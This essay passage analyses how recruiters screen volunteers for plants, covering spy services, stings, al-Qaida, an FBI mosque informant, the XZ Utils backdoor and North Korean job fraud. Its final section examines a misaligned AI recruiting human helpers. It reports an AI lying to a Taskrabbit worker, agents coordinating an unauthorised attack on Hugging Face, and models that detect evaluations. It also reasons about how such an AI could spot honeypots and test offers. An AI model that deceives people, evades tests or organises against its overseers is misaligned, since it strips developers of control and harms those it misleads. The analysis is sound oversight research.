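Online contact can also reduce the risk and trouble of volunteering, since someone using a well-protected connection doesn't have to walk past the guards outside an embassy. The genuine volunteer in the entry rule valued acceptance at 1,000 units and faced 400 units of risk and trouble, so he needed a 40% chance of acceptance. If a safe website cut the 400 to 150, he would need only a 15% chance. The fabricator's risk and trouble might fall from 50 units to 10, but he was already willing to try at a 5% chance, so the website may affect his decision less. It does make repeated attempts easier for him.

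Online contact also helps a service deal with plants. A plant who visits an embassy can see which officer comes out to meet him. If he fills in an online form instead, the service can check his story before any officer meets him. The first stage of testing therefore carries much less risk, even though more of the messages may be worthless.

The appeals may also be useful even if nobody answers them. An opposing government that sees its officials being recruited in public may start to distrust them and repeat some of the CIA's mistakes of the 1960s. It's hard to know how much this matters to the services, which have an interest in seeming confident.

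### Volunteers who meet a false recruiter

Volunteers also have to worry about stings, in which a counterintelligence officer poses as the foreign recruiter they hoped to reach.

Nathan Laatsch worked in computing at the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the US Justice Department, the FBI received a tip in March 2025 that someone had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government. An FBI agent posing as an official of that government then contacted Laatsch. Laatsch copied secret material by hand at work and left it on a thumb drive in a Virginia park. The FBI arrested him in May, when he arrived at another meeting place to hand over more.

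In a sting, the impostor poses as the recruiter, rather than as the volunteer as a plant does, so the volunteer has the problem of hidden quality that the recruiter usually has. He can't easily tell a real foreign officer from an FBI agent, and a real officer can't easily prove who he is without exposing himself.

Stings catch some volunteers and may deter many others. Suppose a genuine volunteer thinks he has a 50% chance of being accepted, which gives him an expected reward of 500 units, and he values the drawbacks and risks of volunteering at 400. He then reads about Laatsch and decides that one in four of the people who answer such offers are counterintelligence officers. His chance of reaching a real recruiter who accepts him falls to 37.5%, and his expected reward falls to 375 units. Since that is less than 400, he doesn't volunteer, even before he accounts for the higher risk of prison.

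Stings should deter plants less than they deter genuine traitors, because a plant's own side will usually protect them from its stings. A government that runs well-publicised stings may therefore leave its opponents with fewer genuine traitors for each plant among their volunteers.

Stings may also give a recruiter somewhat better grounds to suspect eager volunteers, because genuine volunteers who have heard about stings have good reason to move slowly, ask for proof and refuse a hurried meeting. But if they do, he will have to put up with volunteers who keep testing him.

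## Recruiters outside the intelligence services

If the argument against eager volunteers is sound, it should hold for any recruiter whose applicant pool an opponent can enter. Terrorist groups, mosques, free software projects and companies hiring programmers are all in this position. They differ a lot in how open they are and in how hard it is for them to check a newcomer.

### Al-Qaida in Saudi Arabia

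Al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. Its recruiters had more to fear than most from accepting the wrong person, because one informant could have brought down the whole organisation. *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) uses signalling theory to explain whom they chose.

Hegghammer compiled a list of 260 names from the group's magazines, films and biographies of dead members, along with Saudi press and television interviews with captured ones. His core sample was the 69 most active and best-known fighters.

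The group put a great deal of propaganda online and printed its editors' email addresses in its magazines, but Hegghammer found no evidence that it recruited anyone over the internet. Its leaders apologised for not being able to accept online offers and encouraged the volunteers to act independently. This amounts to applying conclusion 6 of the argument to people who volunteer online.

Recruiters seem to have met most future members in private homes or at private lectures by radical preachers. At least 38 of the 69 people in the core sample (55%) had already taken part in a jihad abroad. Hegghammer argues that recruiters trusted this experience because it was hard to get and hard to fake, whereas anyone could declare support for the cause. Several preachers who had voiced extreme anti-American views in 2001 and 2002 went quiet when the situation became serious in 2003.

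Recruiters therefore gave little weight to a man saying he was eager, but could count it in his favour if he had acted on it. At least ten people came to their attention because they were trying to get to Iraq to fight, and at least three because they had prepared or carried out attacks of their own. A recruiter who thought that eager strangers were probably plants would have been wary of all of them.

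The group also preferred not to recruit foreigners. Only 12 of the 260 were Arabs from other countries and none were South Asian, although these groups made up about a quarter of the people living in Saudi Arabia. Hegghammer thinks this was partly because a foreigner's background was harder to check and partly because of prejudice.

The evidence has serious limits. Hegghammer had no first-hand accounts from recruiters. The group's writers wanted its members to look heroic and the government wanted to discredit them, though many of the stories seem too odd and detailed to be pure invention. The sources also cover almost nobody who tried to join and failed, so the 55% share of veterans in the core sample may not show that recruiters preferred them. Most of the people who wanted to join may have been veterans, though Hegghammer says most veterans had no interest in fighting inside Saudi Arabia,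 which makes this less likely. Recruiters may have approached veterans because they already knew them, and the best-known fighters may have been more experienced than the rest.

The study also cannot show how well the recruiters' caution worked, because that would require a count of the informants they kept out and the genuine supporters they turned away.

### An informant at a mosque

A mosque usually has no reason to check newcomers, and the Islamic Center of Irvine, in California, welcomed Craig Monteilh as a convert. The FBI was paying him as an informant in a counterterrorism investigation called Operation Flex. The fullest account of what happened is in *Fazaga v. Walls*, an appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit that local Muslims brought over the surveillance:

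- **July 2006:** Monteilh began attending the mosque. He told the imam that he wanted to convert and later declared his faith at a prayer service. After that he came every day.
- **Early 2007:** His two FBI handlers told him to ask more pointed questions about jihad and to show that he was willing to use violence. He told several people that he had access to weapons.
- **June 2007:** Members had reported him to community leaders and the police, and the mosque obtained a restraining order against him.
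- **October 2007:** The FBI told him that his part in the operation was over.
- **February 2009:** An FBI agent's testimony in another case revealed that he had been an informant.

The judges stressed that they had taken these facts mainly from the plaintiffs' complaint and that most were unproven. The FBI described Operation Flex much more narrowly, as an operation that concerned fewer than 25 people and aimed to prevent terrorist attacks.

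News reports from the time support the main sequence of events. In June 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported that worshippers had at first taken Monteilh for an overzealous convert, and contacted the authorities when he began to talk about jihad and hint at violence. In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI violated 1st Amendment rights of Muslims, suit alleges* (2011), a lawyer for the plaintiffs said Monteilh had also asked invasive questions about people's political views and loyalties.

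Monteilh's zeal was poor evidence of anything, since sincere converts are often zealous too. His talk of violence was much better evidence that something was wrong, but he could have been either a plant or a man who really meant to kill people. The members didn't have to decide which, because reporting him made sense in both cases. An embassy officer usually has to tell plants from genuine volunteers, because he wants to accept only the genuine ones.

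The clearest clues that Monteilh was a plant came from the FBI's response. According to OC Weekly's *Who Was that Mosqued Man?*, members began to suspect that he was an agent provocateur when the FBI refused to investigate him, but members testified in June 2007 that the bureau had opened an investigation. According to another OC Weekly article, Hussam Ayloush, a community leader, telephoned the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office. The official was excited until he heard that the suspect was a white man in Irvine, and then told Ayloush not to bother calling the police. Soon afterwards Monteilh rang Ayloush and the two members who had reported him, furious that they had gone to the FBI. It's hard to see how he could have known so quickly unless someone at the FBI had told him.

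If the complaint is right, Monteilh gave himself away by following instructions. He had spent months collecting telephone numbers and recording conversations, and nobody had reported him. He got into trouble when the FBI wanted to know how people would respond to talk of violence, because finding out required him to talk about violence himself.

Monteilh may also have volunteered eagerly to the FBI. *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026) quotes a statement in which he claimed to have thought up the operation in May 2006 and pitched it to four FBI agents. According to the complaint, however, the FBI was looking for an informant and selected him. Either way, the arrangement turned out badly for the bureau. A senior FBI official in the area had stopped trusting him by mid-2007, and Monteilh later helped the people who sued the FBI, which he now says was his revenge.

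His word is weak evidence for any of this. He has withdrawn some of his earlier declarations, and according to *Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026), the judge was still trying to get a complete set of his notes that September, 15 years after the lawsuit began.

### The helpful stranger at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system depend on it. For years its *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes go into the code, was Lasse Collin, who did the work unpaid. Anyone could send him improvements, and in 2021 someone using the name "Jia Tan" began to do so. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public emails and records of changes to the code:

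- **October 2021:** Tan sent a first, harmless change. More followed, and they still look harmless in hindsight.
- **April to June 2022:** Accounts named "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that it was a hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. By the end of June he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".
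- **December 2022:** Tan could now change the code directly.
- **March 2023:** Tan published a new version of the software for the first time.
- **February 2024:** Tan added a *backdoor*, hidden code that would let the attacker run any command on an affected computer without logging in.
- **March 28, 2024:** A developer named Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor, and the news became public the next day.

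Tan spent about 14 months getting direct access to the code, then used that access for another 14 months before adding the backdoor. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

The impatience came from accounts under the names Kumar and Ens. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so both were probably fake identities created to put pressure on Collin. If so, whoever was behind Tan used them to pose as angry users demanding a new maintainer, while Tan appeared to be a patient helper who happened to be available. A rule against eager volunteers would have made Collin suspicious of Kumar and Ens rather than Tan.

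Another account, "Hans Jansen", supplied a change in June 2023 that later helped the backdoor work. Securelist, a security research site, found that this was Jansen's only contribution to XZ Utils. The account returned nine months later to urge the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the backdoored software. Tan made similar requests to the developers of two other versions. Tan became hasty in the end, but only after Collin had given Tan everything the attack needed.

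One possible reason for the haste is that a developer had proposed a change to another program that would have made the backdoor useless. A recruiter may learn more from sudden haste in someone who has been patient for two years than from haste in a stranger on the first day.

Collin could inspect Tan's contributions far more closely than an embassy officer can inspect a volunteer's story, because he had the code in front of him. But checking it took time, and he needed help because he had so little time. Tan also hid the backdoor where even a careful maintainer might not have looked. Part of it was in test files, whose data people can't easily read. Another part was only in the packaged version that users download, not in the public source code.

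Tan was probably a plant from the start, rather than a genuine volunteer who later changed sides or sold the account. The fake complaints began less than six months after Tan's first contribution, and their senders pushed for the access that the attack later needed.

It is hard to say how often such takeovers happen, because some may go unnoticed. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions a warning by two open-source organisations that people had already tried similar takeovers of JavaScript projects.

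### North Korean job applicants

North Korea has sent thousands of programmers to apply for remote jobs at western companies under false identities. The FBI's October 2026 public notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, estimates that the government takes 85 to 90% of what they earn. The programmers are plants, because a state sends and controls them, but like fabricators they mainly want money. Many do the work they were hired for, or pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. According to the Justice Department, some have also stolen data and extorted their employers.

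The workers need help from people inside the United States. Employers usually send new recruits a laptop, so the workers pay Americans to keep these laptops running at home, in what officials call *laptop farms*. This lets the workers control the laptops from abroad while appearing to be in America. Other helpers take part in interviews, appear on camera or give fingerprints on a worker's behalf.

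Several American prosecutions indicate the scale. The first case in the table is from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, and the second is from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The third, which has not yet led to any convictions, is from Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026). The last column shows the revenue divided by the number of companies.

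| Case | Companies | Stolen identities | Revenue | Revenue per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced July 2025 | 311 | 68 | $17 million | about $55,000 |
| Sentenced April 2026 | more than 100 | at least 80 | more than $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Charged October 2026 | about 70 | not given | more than $3 million | about $43,000 |

The scheme probably earned less per company than most American programmers earn in a year, so many of the jobs can't have lasted long. But it was cheap to run. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman, the woman in the first case, charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, or about 1% of the $17 million. She received eight and a half years in prison.

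On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the third case along with raids on more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Altogether, it had charged 14 people and seized about 187 devices. Estimates of the total income are much larger than the sums in these cases. Fortune puts the total at up to $600 million a year, and Hyde's *FBI* (2026), a news article, repeats a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024.

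Like the counts of Cuban double agents, these figures can't give a base rate. A company that advertises a job also can't use eagerness as a warning sign, since everyone who applies wants the job.

The scheme involves an unusual kind of eagerness that a single employer can't see. The North Koreans pay freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible, but each company sees only one application. Employers would have to share information to discover the pattern. American agencies tried this in the 1950s to detect fabricators who sold to several buyers.

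The FBI warns that no single sign can reliably identify these North Korean workers, and that aggressive checks carry a high risk of turning away qualified people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants are North Korean, and that half of them show some suspicious sign, such as an unusually new professional profile, as do one in ten of the genuine applicants. Rejecting everyone who shows the sign would turn away 100 North Koreans and 980 genuine applicants.

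- If the company rejects everyone with that sign, it stops 100 North Koreans and turns away 980 genuine applicants.
- If it has three such signs, all independent of one another, and rejects only people who show all three, it stops 25 North Koreans and turns away about ten genuine applicants. The other 175 North Koreans get through.

The company does better to treat a single sign as a reason to look more closely, as the officers did with "Gretta". The FBI recommends combining weak signs to decide who deserves more scrutiny, and continuing to check people's identities after hiring them. It also says that filtering out names associated with the scheme is unreliable and can harm the people whose identities the workers stole.

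### Comparing the four recruiters

| | Al-Qaida in Saudi Arabia | Mosque in Irvine | XZ Utils | Companies hiring remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could come forward | Mostly people with the right connections | Anyone | Anyone who could write useful code | Anyone who saw the advertisement |
| What the recruiter could observe | A man's past, through people who knew him | His behaviour, in person, for months | His code, but not who he was | Documents, interviews and work, all at a distance |
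| Cost of checking | Time, and the danger of capture | Low once he talked of violence | Many hours of unpaid work | Modest for one applicant, high for thousands |
| What a false applicant had to spend | Probably years, and some danger | Months of pretending | More than two years of skilled work | An identity and some paid help |
| Whether eagerness was informative | Words told recruiters little, and actions counted in a man's favour | Zeal was not, but talk of violence was | No, because the plant was patient | No, because every applicant wants the job |

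The row on spending mixes two kinds of cost, because the sender may pay some and the plant the rest. Monteilh said the FBI paid him $177,000 (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit revives Muslims’ lawsuit charging FBI with spying at mosques*, 2019). The operation produced no terrorism charges, so the FBI may have got little for its money, whereas North Korea makes a profit from its plants.

These cases support premises 1 and 2 fairly well. Opponents sent plants to three of the recruiters, and al-Qaida's recruiters behaved as if they expected the same. Premise 3 is as hard to test here as it was for intelligence services, since nobody knows what share of converts, code contributors or job applicants are false. Premise 4 is poorly supported, since none of the four cases provides good evidence that plants were more eager at the start than genuine newcomers.

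A recruiter's openness to newcomers didn't determine how badly a plant could fool them. The mosque let anyone in, and its members reported Monteilh within about a year. Collin gave Tan access to XZ Utils only after 14 months of good work, and an outsider found the backdoor. The mosque was better placed to catch a plant because many people met Monteilh and could compare what he had said to each of them, and because some of what he said was alarming in itself. Very few people were watching at XZ Utils, and Tan's contributions gave them no reason for alarm.

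Following Conclusion 6 would also have hurt most of these recruiters. A mosque that refused converts would give up part of its purpose, and a company has to hire somebody. Collin could have refused all help from strangers, but he was already struggling to keep up. Al-Qaida could turn away people who wrote to it online because it could recruit the veterans instead.

### Long service as an investment

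People who doubt a newcomer often wait to see how he works out. Collin took roughly this approach, but Tan's case shows that an opponent may be willing to wait too.

Waiting, like any costly signal, works only if it deters the opponent but not genuine volunteers. Suppose the plant's sender loses five units for each month of useful work and values control of the project at 500 units. The sender should then be willing to wait up to 100 months. A genuine helper enjoys the work, so he loses only two units a month, but he values becoming a maintainer at just 60 units and gives up after 30 months. Any trial long enough to discourage the sender would drive the genuine helper away nearly six years earlier.

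These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is probably common. Running a small software project brings a volunteer some satisfaction and a lot of work, but it can be worth a fortune to someone who wants to break into the computers that use the software.

Waiting deters North Korea's workers even less. The employer pays for their service, so it costs North Korea little, and a longer probation period brings in more salary.

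The share of plants can be higher among long-serving helpers, because a person with orders to stay is less likely to drift away. Suppose 2,000 genuine helpers and two plants start contributing to various projects. Most of the genuine helpers have other things to do, and after two years only 100 of them (5%) remain, along with one of the plants. The share of plants has risen from about 0.1% to about 1%.

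A maintainer would still be foolish to distrust his most loyal helpers on these grounds, since 100 of the remaining 101 are genuine, but he shouldn't treat their loyalty as proof that they are. Two years of good work shows that someone is competent and reliable, which rules out most fabricators. It is much weaker evidence of what that person will do in the third year, because a patient plant would also do good work until then.

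The recruiter keeps the benefit of the work. If Tan had never added the backdoor, XZ Utils would have gained a hard-working maintainer, whatever Tan's motives were. The danger came from the growing access Collin gave Tan in return. By 2024 Tan could publish a new version alone, so the attack needed only one dishonest person. Requiring someone else to check each release would probably have hindered Tan more than another year of waiting, although a small project may have nobody else to ask.

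Opponents can also avoid the wait by using someone else's record. According to the FBI, North Korean workers pay to use Americans' social media and professional accounts, some of which contain years of real activity. The employer sees a long, genuine history that belongs to another person.

Hackers working for North Korea take this further by exploiting trust other people have earned. The FBI's November alert, *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), describes how they take over a person's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. There they play a recording of someone the target knows, fake a technical fault, and offer a "fix" that gives them control of the target's computer. They have stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, and their targets include people who maintain open-source software.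 Tan spent more than a year becoming a maintainer, whereas these hackers try to break into the account of someone who already is one.

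## A misaligned AI looking for human helpers

A *misaligned* AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also want human helpers, and it would face some of the same problems as the human recruiters in the earlier cases. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) examines how such a system might influence the staff of the company that built it. The paper defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI acting on its own towards a goal contrary to that of its developers or users.

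The same terms apply here with little change. The AI is the recruiter. A genuine volunteer wants to help it, perhaps for money or out of sympathy. A plant is a researcher, police officer or employee of the developer who pretends to be a genuine volunteer, and a fabricator is a swindler who claims access he doesn't have or work he hasn't done. The opponent is whoever is trying to keep the AI under control, so most readers will side with the plants in this case. Either mistake by the AI helps the opponent, since a false acceptance may expose the AI and a false rejection deprives it of a helper.

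### Why scenarios include human helpers

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* imagines a huge number of copies of one AI doing much of the world's work while hiding their real goals. They might make themselves independent by recruiting human allies "through persuasion or deception". The article also says that the physical world may slow down an AI that can work only on computers, which is a reason to recruit people.

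*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* gives a more political reason. It describes an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but can't seize infrastructure without a serious risk of being noticed and shut down. Such an AI would do best to build broad public support first and pursue its real aims later. It wouldn't need to vet these supporters much, because it wouldn't have to tell them any secrets.

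*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged all the servers when the imaginary AI went rogue, but by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably regain power, whether by *social engineering* (tricking people into giving help or access), hacking or something they hadn't thought of. This is evidence of what informed people find plausible, which is much weaker than evidence of what an AI would do.

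The helpers might also be inside the company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety argument for a company called RobotCorp with official guidance on human insiders. It calls it surprising that the argument left out the AI's possible influence over employees, and concludes that AI and people could work together, "witting or unwitting". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) includes recruiting human assistance among the signs that an AI is acquiring resources without permission.

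A misaligned AI may need human helpers only temporarily. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines, and so seize power without winning human supporters. That argument is about human plotters, but an AI that could use the same machines would need people just as little.

### What AI agents have done so far

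The documented cases are much more modest than the scenarios. The best evidence of AI agents hiring people comes from RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes it as a marketplace where agents can pay people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to the company's page on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, its experiments include a laundromat managed by an AI.

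For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on February 20. Software had submitted 99 of them directly, including 47 through a connection designed for AI agents. One account, "Clawdia", wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Some accounts posted so quickly that a person was probably not typing by hand, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were operating them. They also found clear signs of fraud, and attributed at least some of it to people using the site's software connections.

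These cases show that agents can hire people, and probably that some have. They don't show a misaligned AI recruiting helpers, because an agent that orders a delivery may be doing what its owner asked.

In an older case, from early 2023, an AI couldn't solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the site Taskrabbit to do it, according to 80,000 Hours. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, the AI lied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle. He had not volunteered, and he did not know he was helping an AI.

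According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), another agent published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected its code. The fake users at XZ Utils also pressured a maintainer, but to get someone else accepted.

In the most serious case, the helpers were other AIs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a very hard hacking test that each was supposed to do alone. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and formed a hierarchy with bosses and assigned jobs. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a board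 nobody had authorised. The case is good evidence that agents can organise without permission, but weak evidence of how they would treat human volunteers.

### Whether opponents would know it takes volunteers

Premise 1 of the argument is that opponents learn that the recruiter accepts volunteers. An embassy has a street address, and everyone assumes that some of the people inside are spies. A hidden AI has no publicly known place where volunteers can go, and if it announced that it wanted helpers, it would also reveal that it was out of control.

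If the AI keeps quiet, sympathisers can't find it either, so it would have to look for them and make the first approach. That would expose it to stake-outs like Cuba's.

The AI could also hire openly without revealing what it is. Opponents would know that somebody was hiring, but not that the employer was a misaligned AI, so they couldn't target it specifically with plants. They could still send plants to employers across the whole market.

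A misaligned AI's opponents would have an advantage that no intelligence service has had, because the developer usually has a copy of the AI and can place it in many invented situations to see which offers it accepts. The KGB needed a traitor inside the CIA to learn how the agency judged volunteers. Lukas Finnveden uses a similar idea in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, arguing that people in the future could find out what past AIs would have decided by running them in realistic situations. The copy might be a poor guide if it recognised the test, or if the hidden AI had changed since the two separated. Even so, a developer could probably learn more about the AI's habits from a copy than the KGB learned about the CIA's from Ames.

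Premise 1 is therefore doubtful for an AI in hiding, but the secrecy that makes it doubtful also keeps genuine volunteers away.

### Who could pose as a sympathiser

Almost anyone could pose as a sympathiser online. One of the two people who studied RentAHuman applied for a job there, followed an Instagram page as the posting asked, and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid them. A journalist describes a similar experience in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and also earned nothing. Neither was trying to deceive a misaligned AI, but a police officer who was could have joined the site just as easily.

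*We need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* suggests advertising products or services that would be very valuable to a rogue agent starting out and nearly useless to a business. A *honeypot* is a trap that exposes whoever takes the bait.

Businesses should have no use for the bait, because even a small share of ordinary agents accepting it can outnumber the rogue ones. Suppose 10,000 ordinary agents and five rogue ones see an offer, and four of the rogue ones accept it. If 1% of the ordinary agents also accept, only four of the 104 takers (4%) are rogue, and the investigators will spend most of their time on innocent customers. If just one ordinary agent accepts, four of the five takers (80%) are rogue.

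The same requirement can reveal the trap, because a cautious AI would have good reason to suspect an offer that suits a rogue agent perfectly and hardly anyone else. Such an offer resembles the volunteer from the missile office, whose access fitted the embassy's needs too well. A more ordinary offer would look safer to the AI but produce more false alarms for the investigators.

A trap can be useful even if the AI recognises it, because the AI may then become afraid of real offers too, just as a recruiter may become afraid of real volunteers after catching plants an opponent wanted caught. The people running the trap would learn nothing about the AI, but they would have made it harder for anyone to help it.

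Premise 2 also covers swindlers, and an AI with money to spend should attract them. If it pays someone to photograph a building, they may send an old picture from the internet. On RentAHuman, however, the workers seem to have had more reason to complain than the employers. Records showed that nobody had filled 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed.

Volunteers also have reason to be wary, because someone who wanted to help a rogue AI couldn't easily tell it from a swindler or police officer impersonating an AI. Stings might therefore deter genuine helpers, as they probably deter would-be spies.

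Premise 2 holds fairly well because plants are easy to send and some people want to send them. Premise 3 is a guess. Nobody has counted the people who would knowingly help a misaligned AI, so nobody can say what share of its volunteers would be plants.

### What a plant could learn from small tasks

A spy usually knows he is working against his own government, even if he is wrong about who employs him, but someone who delivers a parcel for an AI may know only the address. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 postings described the employer as human, including every posting submitted directly by software, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

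The argument against eager volunteers doesn't apply to *unwitting helpers* like these. They volunteer for a job rather than a cause, and the AI doesn't have to judge their loyalty because it hasn't asked for any. A plant among them learns what the job was, how the employer got in touch, and how the payment arrived, which is far less than Cuba's double agents learned from the CIA.

The more people the AI hires, though, the more likely it is to hire a plant. Suppose 1% of the people who take its jobs are plants, and each job goes to a different person at random. After 100 jobs there is a 63% chance that it has hired at least one plant, and after 300 jobs the chance is 95%. It should expect to hire a few. How much this matters depends on whether the opponent can combine what the plants learn from their separate jobs.

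The RentAHuman study suggests that detecting an AI's attempts to recruit people may take much less than a network of plants. Using only public postings, Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of jobs with nearly identical titles. Seven simple rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and only one of those was harmless. They warned that a more careful employer could avoid such rules. Still, someone who can see the whole market may notice a pattern that no single worker could, so the company that runs the website may be a greater danger to the AI than any plant among the workers.

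Giving helpers only small jobs also limits the help the AI can get. A stranger can collect a parcel without knowing why, but an employee with access to the AI's own computers would probably ask questions. The AI could lie to him, as in the Taskrabbit case. If it told him the truth, he would be a real accomplice, and a plant in his position could learn almost everything. The argument about volunteers applies most to these few valuable helpers.

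### Whether eagerness would tell the AI anything

RentAHuman attracted plenty of eager people, though it's hard to say how many. The site reported 539,000 registered workers two weeks after it opened. Futurism's *Meat Space* had been sceptical of its early figures, because the site claimed more than 73,000 people two days after launch but showed only 83 profiles. Applications give a better idea of demand for the work. Mehta and Deshkumar report about 30,000 and 51,000 applications in different parts of their paper, for 12,049 places. Employers filled fewer than 3% of those places.

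Eagerness would not help an AI spot plants on such a site, just as it does not help a company spot North Korean programmers. The applicants were mostly keen to be paid, and a plant would behave the same way.

Someone who knowingly offered to help a rogue AI would be a different kind of person, and their eagerness might be informative. But the AI would usually have only text to go on, and a plant could easily write either an enthusiastic message or a hesitant one. An opponent that had studied copies of the AI could choose whichever style the copies trusted more. The likelihood ratio for eagerness would then be close to 1, or eagerness could even suggest that the volunteer was sincere.

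There seems to be no published experiment on how an AI would vet human volunteers. The closest evidence is in *Agents of Chaos*, a summary of tests on AI agents, which says that the agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful. If a misaligned AI judged strangers in the same way, it would be too trusting. However, these agents were doing ordinary work, and an AI with something to hide might be far more careful.

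### Comparison with a spy service

In some ways an AI would be in a worse position than the CIA was in Moscow. It has no body, so it can't watch a volunteer's face or follow him home unless it gets a person or a machine to do so. It would know most of its contacts only by their online names, and one person can use many names. Serov's officers could secretly watch D before they met him, but an AI that sent someone to check on a volunteer would have to trust that person too.

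The usual counterarguments are that an AI could deal with far more people at once and could withstand losing many of them. A recruiter who gains ten units from a genuine helper and loses one unit from a plant should, by the decision rule for accepting volunteers, accept anyone with more than a 9% chance of being genuine. Small, anonymous jobs might well have gains and losses in this ratio.

But the loss may be much larger. In the Washington exercise, the players shut down AI worldwide once they knew what had happened. If one plant could trigger that reaction, the AI might lose 1,000 units instead of one, and it would need to be more than 99% sure of each helper. Copies don't necessarily protect it, because they share the same habits, so a plant who learned to recognise one might help investigators find the rest.

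The Hugging Face agents' behavior is some evidence that AIs may tolerate losses. Axios reports that they "sacrificed their own" while looking for ways to beat the test. But those losses were among the agents themselves, which OpenAI was running in large numbers, and an AI hiding on a few computers would have fewer to spare.

The AI could also get by with fewer people. 80,000 Hours expects that large numbers of AI workers might bring rapid progress in robotics, after which AIs could do physical work themselves. Suppose a helper is worth 100 units to the AI when only people can carry boxes and five when robots can do it as well, while a plant does 50 units of harm in either case. The AI would accept a volunteer with a 40% chance of being genuine in the first case and refuse him in the second.

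Refusing all volunteers could therefore become a policy with little downside for an AI, though it would have deprived the CIA of most of its best Soviet sources. Plants would then be least useful against the most capable systems, which are also the ones people would most want to catch.

### False offers as tests

Developers can send plants to an AI before it escapes. They already test models by staging situations in which the models seem to have a chance to misbehave. Finnveden describes tests in which the AI seems to have an opportunity to take power from humans or prepare to do so. A stranger's offer to help it escape could be one such test.

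A test of this kind takes much less effort than running a human plant, because a developer can write one false offer and show it to a thousand copies of the model. The developer also controls everything else the model sees, so the model has no independent information to check the offer against, whereas the CIA could compare what Zhomov said with what it knew from other sources.

Such tests greatly reduce the share of offers that are real. Suppose models receive 1,000 false offers of help for every real one. A model that recognised 900 of the false offers and never mistook the real one for a test would still be left with 100 false offers and one real one, so each remaining offer would have only about a 1% chance of being real. It would be sensible for the model to distrust every offer.

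Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises an international panel's finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

As an example, suppose 99% of well-aligned models refuse a false offer of help, and 80% of misaligned models refuse it too, mostly because they suspect a test. An evaluator who starts at even odds should conclude:

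- if the model accepts, there is a 95% chance that it is misaligned;
- if the model refuses, there is still a 45% chance that it is misaligned.

The CIA's escape test for Zhomov was similarly lopsided, but in his case accepting the offer would have cleared him.

These tests can still make people safer when models suspect them. A misaligned model that refuses every offer because it might be a test will also refuse the real ones. This protection lasts only as long as the model can't tell tests from real offers, so it would be unwise to assume that a model has good character because it behaves well when it suspects a test.

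### When honest offers become unbelievable

People may also want to make AIs honest offers. A developer might promise a model money or computing time if it admits that its goals differ from the developer's, or if it stops hiding what it can do. Such deals could leave both sides better off than a conflict. The objection to routinely making false offers is that it teaches models to disbelieve honest ones.

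Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains that a model would have good reason to doubt what people tell it, because researchers routinely lie to models in tests, no law protects an AI from fraud, and developers choose what it learns. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* adds that if models learn to recognise tests and fail them on purpose, developers will have to rely more on honest disclosure, which the lies put at risk.

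Here the human is the volunteer, and the AI has to judge whether the offer is genuine. Suppose a model would gain 50 units from an honest deal and lose five by revealing itself in response to a false one. If one offer in 100 is honest, the expected gain from accepting is 0.5 units and the expected loss is about five, so the model should keep quiet. If one in five is honest, the expected gain is ten units and the expected loss is four, so it should accept.

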